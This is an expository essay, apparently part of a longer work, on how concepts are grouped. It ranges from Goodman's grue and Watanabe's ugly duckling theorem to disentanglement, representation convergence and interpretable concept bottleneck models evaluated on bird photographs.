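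| Group | Contains A and B | Contains A and D | Contains B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | | | |
| A | | | |
| B | | | |
| D | | | |
| A, B | × | | |
| A, D | | × | |
| B, D | | | × |
| A, B, D | × | × | × |

Each pair shares exactly two attributes, so no pair is more alike than another. More generally, any two of n things share the same number of attributes, 2^(n−2), because a group that contains both can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 (Imafuku, 2025, *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*). The number of attributes that both things lack is also the same for every pair, so counting those doesn't make any pair more alike either.

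The group of A and D is easy to describe, despite the obvious objection that nothing real corresponds to it. Suppose A hatched before the others. Then A is white and first, B is white and not first, and D is neither. Call a bird "matched" if it is both white and first or neither of the two. A and D are matched, and B isn't. Someone who grew up with the words "matched" and "first" would find "white" contrived, and would define a white bird as one that is both matched and first or neither of the two. The two definitions have the same form, so there is no logical reason to prefer "white".

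We can avoid this result by giving some groups more weight. If the group of white birds counts 3 and every other group counts 1, the two swans share a total weight of 4, and each swan shares 2 with the duckling. A table of attributes like Wille's implicitly weights groups too, since every group without its own column starts with a weight of zero. So the theorem shows only that anyone who finds the swans more alike has favoured some attributes in advance, not that a swan and a duckling really are as alike as two swans.

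People could agree on which things are alike and still group them wrongly. In 1928, Rudolf Carnap tried to recover attributes such as colours from likeness alone, by grouping things so that any two resemble each other in some respect. Nelson Goodman found counterexamples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates with coloured bars. If one bar is green and black, another black and red, and a third red and green, any two of them share a colour, so Carnap's method groups all three, even though they have no colour in common.

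### Grue emeralds

Goodman's best-known example concerns prediction. Call something "grue" if it is examined before 2050 and is green, or is not examined before 2050 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for an emerald first examined in 2051, the first statement predicts green and the second predicts blue.

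Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on which words are basic. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things examined before 2050 that are blue and things not examined by then that are green. A person whose language had "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need the date to define "green", which would cover things examined before 2050 that are grue and things not examined by then that are bleen. "White" and "matched" are symmetric in the same way, and Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both cases in *Epistemological Relativity*.

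Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have made many successful predictions with "green", or with other words for the same things, and none with "grue", so he prefers "green". This describes what people do, but it doesn't explain why predictions with "green" should keep succeeding, since predictions with "grue" would have succeeded equally often up to now. Entrenched groupings can also be bad, like the four humours, by which European doctors sorted illnesses for centuries.

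### What might favour a grouping

Realists about natural kinds say that the world contains better and worse groupings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts dogs with round green things, a class that includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Knowing that something is a dog allows many further predictions about it, while knowing that it is round and green allows hardly any. Social groups can also support predictions, even when they depend on a convention such as marriage. In many societies, unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy and political views. But round green things also share endless trivial attributes, so a test based on prediction has to count only the attributes worth predicting, and choosing those raises the original problem again.

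Several philosophers, including Richard Boyd, add that the attributes of a natural kind occur together because they have shared causes. This explains why predictions about dogs keep succeeding. It also counts against "grue", since whatever makes emeralds green doesn't depend on whether anyone has examined them. A speaker of the grue language could redescribe those causes in her own terms, so the argument against her depends on beliefs about how the world works as well as on logic. That is no great weakness, because Watanabe's theorem only rules out an answer that makes no assumptions.

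Still, people don't always group things by their causes or inner make-up. In experiments the psychologist Barbara Malt published in 1994, people counted sewer water as water but not tea, even though they believed that tea is almost entirely H₂O and that sewer water contains much less. Where a liquid comes from and how people use it also seem to matter.

Convexity excludes "grue" if the dimensions are colour and time, but not if someone replaces colour with a dimension that runs from grue to bleen.

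Usefulness explains groupings that the other candidates leave out. "Things to take from one's home during a fire" is a useful category during the fire but has little value afterwards. Different purposes can also support different groupings of the same things. Botanists call a tomato a fruit, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that it was a vegetable for tax purposes because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words. Antirealists, who deny that there are natural kinds, can accept all this, but they then have to explain why "dog" is useful to many people with different purposes. Shared causes are the most obvious explanation.

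### Short descriptions

Computer scientists often favour whatever has the shortest description. Imafuku applies this to Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem by giving more weight to groups that a short program can pick out. A single number sets the strength of this preference. When it is zero, programs of every length count equally and Watanabe's result holds, while at high values only the shortest program matters.

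The underlying measure is Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it has y as an input. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, uses these to define concepts without any labels from people. Records x₁, …, xₙ form a "determination" if, for each of them,

K(xᵢ | all the others) ≈ 0

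which means that a very short program can recover any missing record from the rest. In the simplest case, the records are two bits and a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. Any two of the three then fix the remaining one. Hu calls each member of a determination a concept.

Suppose a birdwatcher splits her diary into the entries about birds and everything else. The diary, the bird entries and the remainder form a determination, because any two of them are enough to reconstruct the third. The diary, its odd pages and its even pages also form a determination. Hu distinguishes natural splits from unnatural ones by measuring excess information, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately rather than together. If the diary takes 10,000 bits, the bird entries 6,000 and the remainder 4,200, the excess is 200. The odd and even pages might take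 6,500 each, an excess of 3,000, because both halves contain information about birds and about everything else.

Hu's scheme assigns each new piece of experience to the concept that gives the shortest description of it, so concepts can grow, shrink, split or merge. PLANET, for example, shrank when astronomers excluded Pluto. The scheme also suggests why conveying a concept usually takes little information. Someone who has never seen an avocado needs only a few examples or a short description, because she can work out the rest from experience she shares with the speaker.

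Low excess can't be the only requirement, since an undivided diary has no excess. No program can calculate K for every input, so in practice we use the shortest description found so far. A more basic difficulty is that length depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. That difference hardly matters for a long diary, but the programs for "green" and "grue" also differ by only a few bits, and in a language with "grue" built in, the program for "grue" could be the shorter one. Judging concepts by brevity therefore requires choosing a favoured vocabulary, just as judging them by likeness requires choosing favoured attributes.

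### Factors that data cannot reveal

A network that learns from unlabelled photographs faces the same problem. Suppose each photograph of a bird depends on independent factors, such as the bird's size and colour. A disentangled representation would keep these factors separate. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can find such a representation from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the method and the data.

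The proof shows that for any set of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many alternative sets with exactly the same statistical distribution, in which every factor depends on all the original ones. The original set and any alternative could generate the same photographs, so a method that uses only photographs can't identify which set produced them. Whatever representation it finds is therefore entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

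For example, let s be size and c be colour, on scales where each independently follows the same bell curve around zero. Define two new factors:

u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2

These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Solving for the old factors gives s = (u + v)/√2 and c = (u − v)/√2, so each pair defines the other by the same formulas, as "green" and "grue" do. The example uses bell curves for simplicity, but the theorem also covers other distributions, including flat ones.

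Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets whose true factors they knew. Random starting points and settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true factors. They also did not find that disentangled representations reduced the amount of data needed for later tasks.

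The theorem is about arbitrary data, but real photographs may have some structure that lets a method find the right factors, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) argues. Such a method would still rely on an assumption, though the assumption would be correct.

Other results identify assumptions under which hidden factors can be recovered. By 1994, it was known that this is possible when the data are a weighted sum of independent factors that don't follow bell curves. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for language models. It assumes that hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, generate text, and shows that a model's activations for a text are then approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given that text. The result also requires that there be enough variety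 among the possible next words, that the text nearly determine which concepts are present, and that the possible next words differ little in which concepts they suggest.

Many different sets of concepts could still produce the same sum. To choose between them, Liu and colleagues assume that only a few concepts are active in any text. They grant that several solutions may fit equally well in practice, and that some may capture noise. They also define their hidden variables as understandable to humans, so their proof can't show that the concepts in a real model are understandable.

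### How many kinds of penguin

People have this problem too, and they might not all favour the same attributes. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person compared 36 pairs with a single target, which was one of ten animals or ten politicians, and saw every pair twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing.

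A statistical method then grouped people with similar answers, allowing for this inconsistency and with a bias toward fewer groups. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two people picked at random had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group for an animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. Yet people expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

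In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether attributes such as "smart" applied to the same animals and politicians, and the number of groups was similar. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Marti and colleagues report that two random people agreed on 50% of the similarity questions on average, and on as few as 33% for some words. The 33% figure looks wrong. If a proportion p of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. The estimates of shared concepts come from the groups and don't depend on this figure, but the method would divide people into groups even if their views varied gradually.

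Whether these groups have different concepts depends on the theory. A holist would say they do, while an atomist would say that everyone has the concept PENGUIN but some people associate different information with it. The atomist's description seems better here, since the participants would presumably have agreed about which birds are penguins. Still, the study shows that people who share a word may not associate the same similarities with it. Language may reduce these differences. According to *Mind Melds*, verbal labels bring people's representations closer together, as we would expect if people with the same colour words group the blues together and the reds together.

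### People compared with models

Comparisons between people and models give mixed results. Frankland's study found that vision networks broadly match people in which photographs they treat as alike. In 2025, Dorszewski and colleagues linked a closer match to more convex classes.

Language models can group things by a different kind of likeness than people do. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared concepts from the same topic with synonyms. Three of the four models clearly grouped the related concepts, but only one clearly grouped the synonyms. A person who understands two synonyms treats them as expressing the same concept, whereas "nest" and "egg" are only related. The result suggests that most of these models grouped concepts by which words tend to occur near each other, though four models are too few to show how common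 this is.

### Do models converge?

If large models all came to use the same groupings without being instructed to, that would be evidence that the groupings reflect structure in the data, and perhaps in the world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from images or text. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that visible things are copies of ideal forms.

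Their main evidence came from photographs with captions. For each photograph, they found the k other photographs with the nearest activations in a vision model, then the k captions nearest to its own caption in a language model. The score is the average proportion of neighbours the two lists share, and it rises as the models become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

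*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that, if better models approach an ideal representation of reality and brains share that representation, models should match brain activity more closely as they improve. Such a match would be indirect evidence about concepts, since two systems can resemble each other overall and still differ on which things fall under BIRD.

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that scores comparing the whole pattern of similarities among all the inputs rise with the number of dimensions in the activations, even for unrelated models. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 40 layers each allow 1,600 comparisons, and the highest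 of 1,600 scores can be high by chance. The neighbour score is less affected by extra dimensions. For k neighbours and n inputs, its chance level is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that photographs went with the wrong captions, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffled pairs usually reach. The growing similarity in the whole pattern then largely disappeared. Models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. For instance, a robin's nearest neighbour might be a sparrow in two models, but nearer in one than in the other. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the scores differ in what they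 compare as well as in scale, and also finds agreement in relations across the whole set of inputs.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a real trend, because it adjusts the best match over all layers, and the chance level of that match also changes with the model. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that whether the whole pattern converges remains an open question.

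They also answer the criticism that the neighbour score drops sharply on larger sets of photographs. In a larger set, the ten nearest photographs are much closer to the original, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. The score stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set.

Models might also resemble each other because people build them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models, whose connection strengths were random, had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. If similarity came mainly from learning about the world, training should have raised it. But the hypothesis is about what happens as trained models improve, and they could still converge from a lower starting point. The stronger evidence against it is that trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their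 reasoning failed. They apparently took in the problems in similar ways but did not share a method for solving them.

Even full convergence wouldn't prove that models had found the real kinds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem that troubled Fodor. If hawks in the training photographs usually sit on bare branches, two networks could both learn a pattern that responds to hawks or bare branches, and their activations would match. To find out what the pattern tracks, someone would have to show the networks a hawk in flight and a bare branch without a hawk.

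## Models built on concepts that people choose

Engineers can choose the concepts first and train a network to compute its answer from them, so that they don't have to guess whether a pattern in the network tracks hawks or bare branches. They call the result a concept bottleneck model. The idea was about ten years old when Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied it to modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, which is still the standard test.

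### From photograph to attributes to species

The model has two parts. The first, g, takes a photograph x and scores each attribute on a fixed list, such as "black wings". The second, f, predicts the species from these scores alone, so the model's output is f(g(x)). For the birds, f computed a weighted total of the scores for each species, using that species' own weights, and predicted the species with the highest total.

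Training requires photographs for which people have recorded both the species and the attributes. Engineers can train the two parts separately, or train them jointly to minimise

(error on species) + λ × (error on attributes)

where λ sets how much the attributes count. With λ at zero, this is an ordinary network.

Suppose the model gives a crow a high score for "red wings". A person who sees the mistake can correct the wing-colour scores, and f then computes a new answer. This isn't possible with an ordinary network, because nobody knows which of its numbers represent wing colour.

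The jointly trained model identified the right species in 80.1% of new photographs, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network and 76.0% for a model whose parts were trained separately. All the bottleneck models got about 97% of the attributes right. Correcting attributes raised the accuracy on birds, but a large gain took several corrections. Koh and colleagues also used models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten signs, such as bone spurs. Correcting two signs cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In both cases a program made the corrections from recorded labels, so the tests don't show how well a person would do.

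The bottleneck also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute such as "black wings" appeared against several backgrounds during training.

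More recently, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, compared several types of model on the same birds:

| Type of model | Species right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% |
| Bottleneck with attributes suggested by a language model | 80% |
| Concept embedding model | 76% |
| Plain concept bottleneck | 65% |

The underlying networks differ from those used in 2020, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, the plain bottleneck and the ordinary network both reached 77%, and the concept embedding model reached 79%.

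A concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers for each attribute, one for its presence and one for its absence. It averages the two lists, weighted by the attribute's score, and passes the result to f. The lists vary from photograph to photograph, so f receives more information than the score alone.

### One value per species

The bird data came with 312 attributes, and a single online worker who was not a bird expert had labelled each photograph. Some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled as having black wings, all of them were given that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which left 112.

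The vote makes the data fit the classical theory. Every member of a species has every attribute on the species' list, and no two species have the same list, so each list defines its species. If males and females of a species look different, the sex with fewer photographs is labelled with the other's plumage.

Voting can also make attributes co-extensive. Suppose the first three of a species' five photographs show a black throat and the last three show a grey crown. Only the middle photograph shows both, but each attribute appears in a majority of the photographs, so voting assigns both to all five. After voting, an attribute applies to either every photograph of a species or none. Two attributes that win the vote in exactly the same species therefore become co-extensive, like having a heart and having kidneys, and training on these labels cannot teach a network to tell them apart.

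Many birds don't fit the definition of their species, as Wittgenstein's followers would expect. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the voted labels with the original ones and found that they agree in about 82% of cases, or 84% where the worker was certain. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen an attribute that isn't on the species' list.

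This makes the 97% accuracy on attributes look suspicious. Some of the disagreements are the workers' mistakes, which a good network could avoid. But when a bird is sitting on its legs, a network has to recognise the species and fill in the usual legs to get those labels right. The bottleneck is supposed to guarantee the opposite order, from attributes to species. The corrections have the same flaw because they used the voted values, which carry information about the species as well as the bird in the photograph. Koh and colleagues left out attributes that were hidden in the photograph, and acknowledged that their results were still optimistic.

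### Leakage

A score can also carry information unrelated to the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every 4 and every 5 from the data and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. Since none of the remaining digits was a 4 or a 5, the second network should have done no better than chance (50%), but it got 69% right.

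The scores were all low, but they were informative because they varied with the main way in which the images differ from each other. That dimension alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so leakage can occur even when the two parts are trained separately.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent attributes were present, but the model had scores for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured success by the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case, counting ties as half. A model given only the true values of two attributes can reach at most 0.875, because a quarter of such pairs are tied. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two scores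 also contained information about the third attribute.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 doesn't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a lot of information about an image. In the models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on voted labels, the species accuracy recoverable from a plain bottleneck's scores fell only from 69.0% to 68.5% after rounding.

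*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measuring leakage as the extra information that a score contains about the answer, compared with the attribute's true value. A second measure is the extra information that two scores contain about each other, compared with the true values of their attributes. Low leakage does not show that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model had almost no leakage because it computed its answer from the image and hardly used its concepts.

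### Heads that stand in for tails

Saralajew and colleagues tested how much the attributes reveal about the species by training classifiers on each photograph's original attribute labels, without the photograph. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a concept bottleneck and 76.9% for a concept embedding model that worked from photographs and voted labels. The original labels are noisy and record only yes or no, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit on how accurately the attributes can predict species. Still, the gap is too large to assume that the models predict the species through their attributes.

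The concept embedding model gets part of its accuracy from information outside its scores. A simple classifier that received only the scores identified 69.7% of the species correctly, about 7 percentage points below the full model. When the researchers trained on the original labels, the gap was 15 points.

Much of the rest comes from looking at the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues built versions in which each score depends on a single small patch of the photograph:

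| Area behind each score | Attributes right | Species recoverable from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Patches also let us check where a score comes from. In the 33-pixel version, the patch behind an attribute of the head was near the head 80% of the time, but the patch behind an attribute of the body was near the right part only 18% of the time. The network was mostly using the head to predict wings, bellies and tails. Co-extensive labels should lead to this result. If every bird with a certain head also has a certain tail in the data, the network can use either as evidence, and heads are easier to recognise. Training on the original labels reduced the imbalance, to 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, though the patches for tails and legs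 were still nearly always in the wrong place.

The concept embedding model failed a different test. When the researchers blurred the part that an attribute describes, the attribute's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a random blur would have caused about half of that drop. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone reading the scores could not have told why.

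An attacker can also change a model's explanation without changing its final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes attacks that add or remove concepts in the explanation by making small changes to an image.

### Is leakage always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because people can rarely list every attribute that matters. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on only 22 of the bird attributes. A bottleneck with little leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra unnamed numbers, which could carry any other information to the answer, was correct 73.3% of the time.

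A common worry is that such a model can ignore the named scores, so a person's corrections will have no effect. This happened without special training. The corrections worked after Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty for naming the wrong species when the true attributes had replaced the scores. The model also predicted its 22 attributes almost as well as the stricter model. For a typical species, about 4.3 of the five largest weights were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starts.

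This is good evidence that leaky models can be corrected, but weaker evidence that people can understand them. The leaky model has 522 weights per species, and the 517 smallest can together outweigh the five largest. These smaller weights must often determine the answer, or accuracy would not have risen by 26 points. Still, when the list of attributes is known to be incomplete, a more accurate model that can be corrected seems better, as long as its users know that the named attributes explain only part of each answer.

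### Directions and regions

Labelling thousands of photographs is expensive, and the network that someone wants to explain may already exist. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for this purpose. The user collects perhaps a hundred images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a hundred that don't, and records the network's activations for each. A program then finds a flat boundary between the two groups. If z is the list of activations, the concept applies when

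w · z + b > 0

The vector w is at right angles to the boundary and points towards "more striped". One can then calculate how much the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved a little in that direction.

This assumes a strict version of Gärdenfors's theory. He requires a concept to be a convex region, whereas a flat boundary makes both the concept and everything outside it convex. Critics would point to concepts of other shapes. Suppose one activation is 1 if a bird is white and 0 if not, another is 1 if it hatched first and 0 if not, and the concept "matched" applies to (1, 1) and (0, 0) but not to (1, 0) or (0, 1). To include the first two points, a flat boundary must satisfy w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To exclude the other two, it must satisfy w₁ + b ≤ 0 and w₂ + b ≤ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These results contradict each other, so no flat boundary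 can separate the birds that are "matched" from those that aren't.

It is less clear how often this matters for concepts that people care about. When Koh and colleagues used flat boundaries to look for the bird attributes in an ordinary network, they got 91% right, compared with 97% for the bottleneck models. The network may have represented some attributes in a way that no flat boundary can capture, or may not have represented them at all.

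Concept activation regions, which Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed in 2022, allow curved boundaries. A new image counts as striped if its activations are similar enough to those of the striped examples, even if the examples form several clusters. This is close to exemplar theory, and it can handle "matched". But a classifier with a flexible boundary may find a concept that the network doesn't use. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. If a network just copied its input, a powerful enough classifier could find any visible concept in its activations. Requiring a flat boundary is a crude way to prevent this.

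Critics of similarity would also ask in what respect the examples are alike, and the failure they predict does occur. Schwalbe and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, for more than 50 concepts and seven networks. The concept vectors often encoded the background as well as the object. Some worked less well on road scenes, which is a serious fault if they are meant to check whether a car's vision system recognises animals. Varying the backgrounds in the examples removed part of the bias. The rest probably remains because the network's own activations mix the animal with its usual surroundings.

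### Is the attribute there, and where?

Concept vectors can also replace the first part of a bottleneck, so people don't have to label every photograph. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested such a model on the birds. For each photograph, they found the attribute that contributed most to the prediction, measuring contribution as the attribute's score multiplied by its weight for the predicted species. Even when the model named the right species, the bird had this attribute only 55% of the time. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top attribute was "white throat".

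The attribute with the highest score, regardless of weight, was present 85% of the time. So the scores are often reasonable, and most of the problem arises when the model uses them to predict a species. Some absent attributes may have contributed to the prediction because they were absent. A negative score times a negative weight is positive, so *not* having a white throat can be evidence for a redstart. But listing only "white throat" would still mislead the reader.

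Aysel and colleagues also mapped where in the photograph each top attribute came from. When they marked the most active twelfth of the photograph, it contained the right body part 13.3% of the time. A twelfth chosen at random would contain a given point about 8% of the time. When they marked half of the photograph, it contained the right part 59% of the time. They expect a bottleneck trained on labels for each photograph to do better. Results from Saralajew and colleagues suggest that it would, but not by enough for tails and legs.

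### Stored cases

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes prototype-based models, which need no named attributes and instead compare each input with representative cases learned in training. In the best-known design, ProtoPNet (2019), these cases are patches of training photographs, such as one bird's red crown. For each stored patch, the model finds the part of a new photograph with the most similar activations. It then adds up the similarities, using a separate set of weights for each species. It can show the user each stored patch beside the matching part of the new photograph.

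A psychologist would call these patches exemplars, since they are individual cases rather than summaries. The model can store one patch from a male and another from a female, so neither sex has to match the other's description, which is an advantage over voted definitions.

The old objection to similarity also applies here. Two crowns may have similar activations because of their colour, texture or lighting, and putting them side by side doesn't show which. The match may not even depend on the crown, because in the later layers of a network the numbers for one position can depend on most of the image. Saralajew and colleagues cite two studies which found that these numbers need not correspond to that position in the photograph. Restricting each comparison to a small patch establishes where the match is but not what it means, as the heads that stood in for tails showed.

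### Concepts within concepts

The lists so far are flat. They include "contains vegetables" and "contains onions" without relating the two. Hill and colleagues built a model with two levels of concepts, in which people label only the broad ones. A sparse autoencoder then finds a few recurring patterns in the activations that a concept embedding model computes for a broad concept such as "contains vegetables", and each pattern becomes a candidate for a narrower concept.

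Twenty people judged the results on ImageNet. They agreed that the narrower concept was an example of the broader one, or the same thing, in 68% of cases, compared with 4% for randomly chosen words. They agreed that a photograph showed the narrower concept in 55% of cases, compared with 1% for random photographs. The method is clearly better than chance, but a user who trusted its labels would be wrong quite often. On the birds, the two-level model named 74% of the species correctly, slightly fewer than the ordinary concept embedding model.

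The structure resembles Wille's lattice, where the extent of a lower concept is part of the extent of a higher one. But here a broad concept can apply only if one of its narrower concepts does, so a dish of leeks doesn't count as containing vegetables unless the narrower concepts include leeks or something like them. Also, when a person confirms one narrower concept, the model sets the others to zero, so confirming that a soup contains onions marks carrots as absent even if they are in the soup. This is harmless for concepts that exclude each other, such as the possible values of a digit, but wrong for ingredients, which can occur together.

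### Choosing a list

Radiologists had labelled each knee x-ray with concepts they already use to grade arthritis. The bird labels came from online workers, and newer systems take candidate attributes from a language model. An established list of concepts is preferable if the people who will read the explanations also use it. Even then, two people may apply the same word differently, so it makes sense to have several people label a sample and to drop or redefine the concepts they disagree on.

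A list of concepts can be too fine for its labellers, as with red and rufous bellies, but a coarse list loses useful distinctions. Koh and colleagues dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had, although rare attributes are often the most useful for identifying a species. They also dropped eight of the 18 x-ray signs because those were almost always absent. Such signs are hard to learn from few examples, but a doctor may particularly want to know about them.

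Designers also have to decide whether a concept can apply to a degree. The bird data split each colour into yes-or-no questions, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes, so red is no closer to brown than to blue. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as any function that gives each input a number from 0 to 1, which allows for degrees. But most bottleneck models treat the number as a probability. A score of 0.6 for "red belly" could then mean that the belly is reddish or that it is half hidden by a leaf, and a person needs to know which before correcting the score. Using separate numbers for degree and certainty would avoid the confusion.

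Finally, one can test whether the list of concepts is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a list complete if, for someone who already knows a bird's attributes, the photograph adds no information about its species. Kůr and colleagues ask instead how well the best possible function of the concept scores could reproduce the model's own outputs, including its mistakes. A list could pass one test and fail the other, for instance if it covers everything that distinguishes the species but the model relies on the background. For the first test, one can train a classifier on the true attributes alone and compare it with a network that sees the photographs. For the birds, the classifier's accuracy is roughly 37% and the network's is roughly 80%. This test requires labels that describe individual photographs. With the voted labels, each species has its own combination of attributes, so a look-up table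 would name every bird correctly and the 112 attributes would seem complete.

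## Goguen's definition in theories of interpretable models

A reader may take "red belly" in a model's explanation to mean something other than what the model's score measures. Even if the two match, she may be unable to work out the model's answer from the scores. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) tried to define interpretability to cover both problems, using Goguen's definition of a concept.

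They call a model interpretable to a user if two routes lead to the same answer. One is to run the model and translate its output into her words. The other is to translate the input into her words and let her reason it out herself. If m is the model, h is the user's reasoning and τ is the translation, then for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Suppose a model receives two numbers describing a picture of a 0 or a 1. The first translates as "it is a one", the second as "it is red", and the model's output as "it is even". Given the input (0, 0), the model outputs 1, which means "even". The user hears "not a one and not red", concludes that the picture shows a 0, and also says "even".

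Barbiero and colleagues accept that, by this definition, any model is interpretable to some user under some translation. A translation could turn every output into "some number", and a user who always says "some number" would then agree with the model perfectly. Such a translation loses meaning, as does translating both "wild bird" and "poultry" as "bird". The definition therefore also needs a rule for which translations preserve meaning, which the concepts are meant to provide.

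### Red, rubrum and unum

Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as Goguen did, by a set of sentences and a set of objects that determine each other. Their example has five objects:

| | red | one, and not a fruit | zero | even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red 1 | × | × | | |
| red 0 | × | | × | × |
| 1 in another colour | | × | | |
| 0 in another colour | | | × | × |
| red object that isn't a numeral | × | | | |

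"Red" is true of three objects, and no other sentence is true of all three, so "red" and those objects form a concept. A more specific concept has the red 0 as its only object, and its sentences are "red", "zero" and "even". Barbiero and colleagues list only "red" and "zero", which is a mistake by their own definition, because the red 0 is also even.

A translation is sound if it preserves these pairings on the same objects. Translating "red" into Latin as "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same things. Translating it as "unum" (one) is not, since "unum" is false of the red 0. This rule also excludes "some number" as a translation of "even" if the objects include an odd number.

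In effect, two words are sound translations of each other if they have the same extension among the objects at hand. "Zero" and "even" have the same extension in the table, so "par", the Latin for "even", would be an equally sound translation of "zero". Adding a row for the numeral 2 would reveal the error. But no further row could reveal the error of translating "equilateral" with a word for "equiangular", and no real animal is likely to reveal the error of translating "has a heart" with a phrase for "has kidneys".

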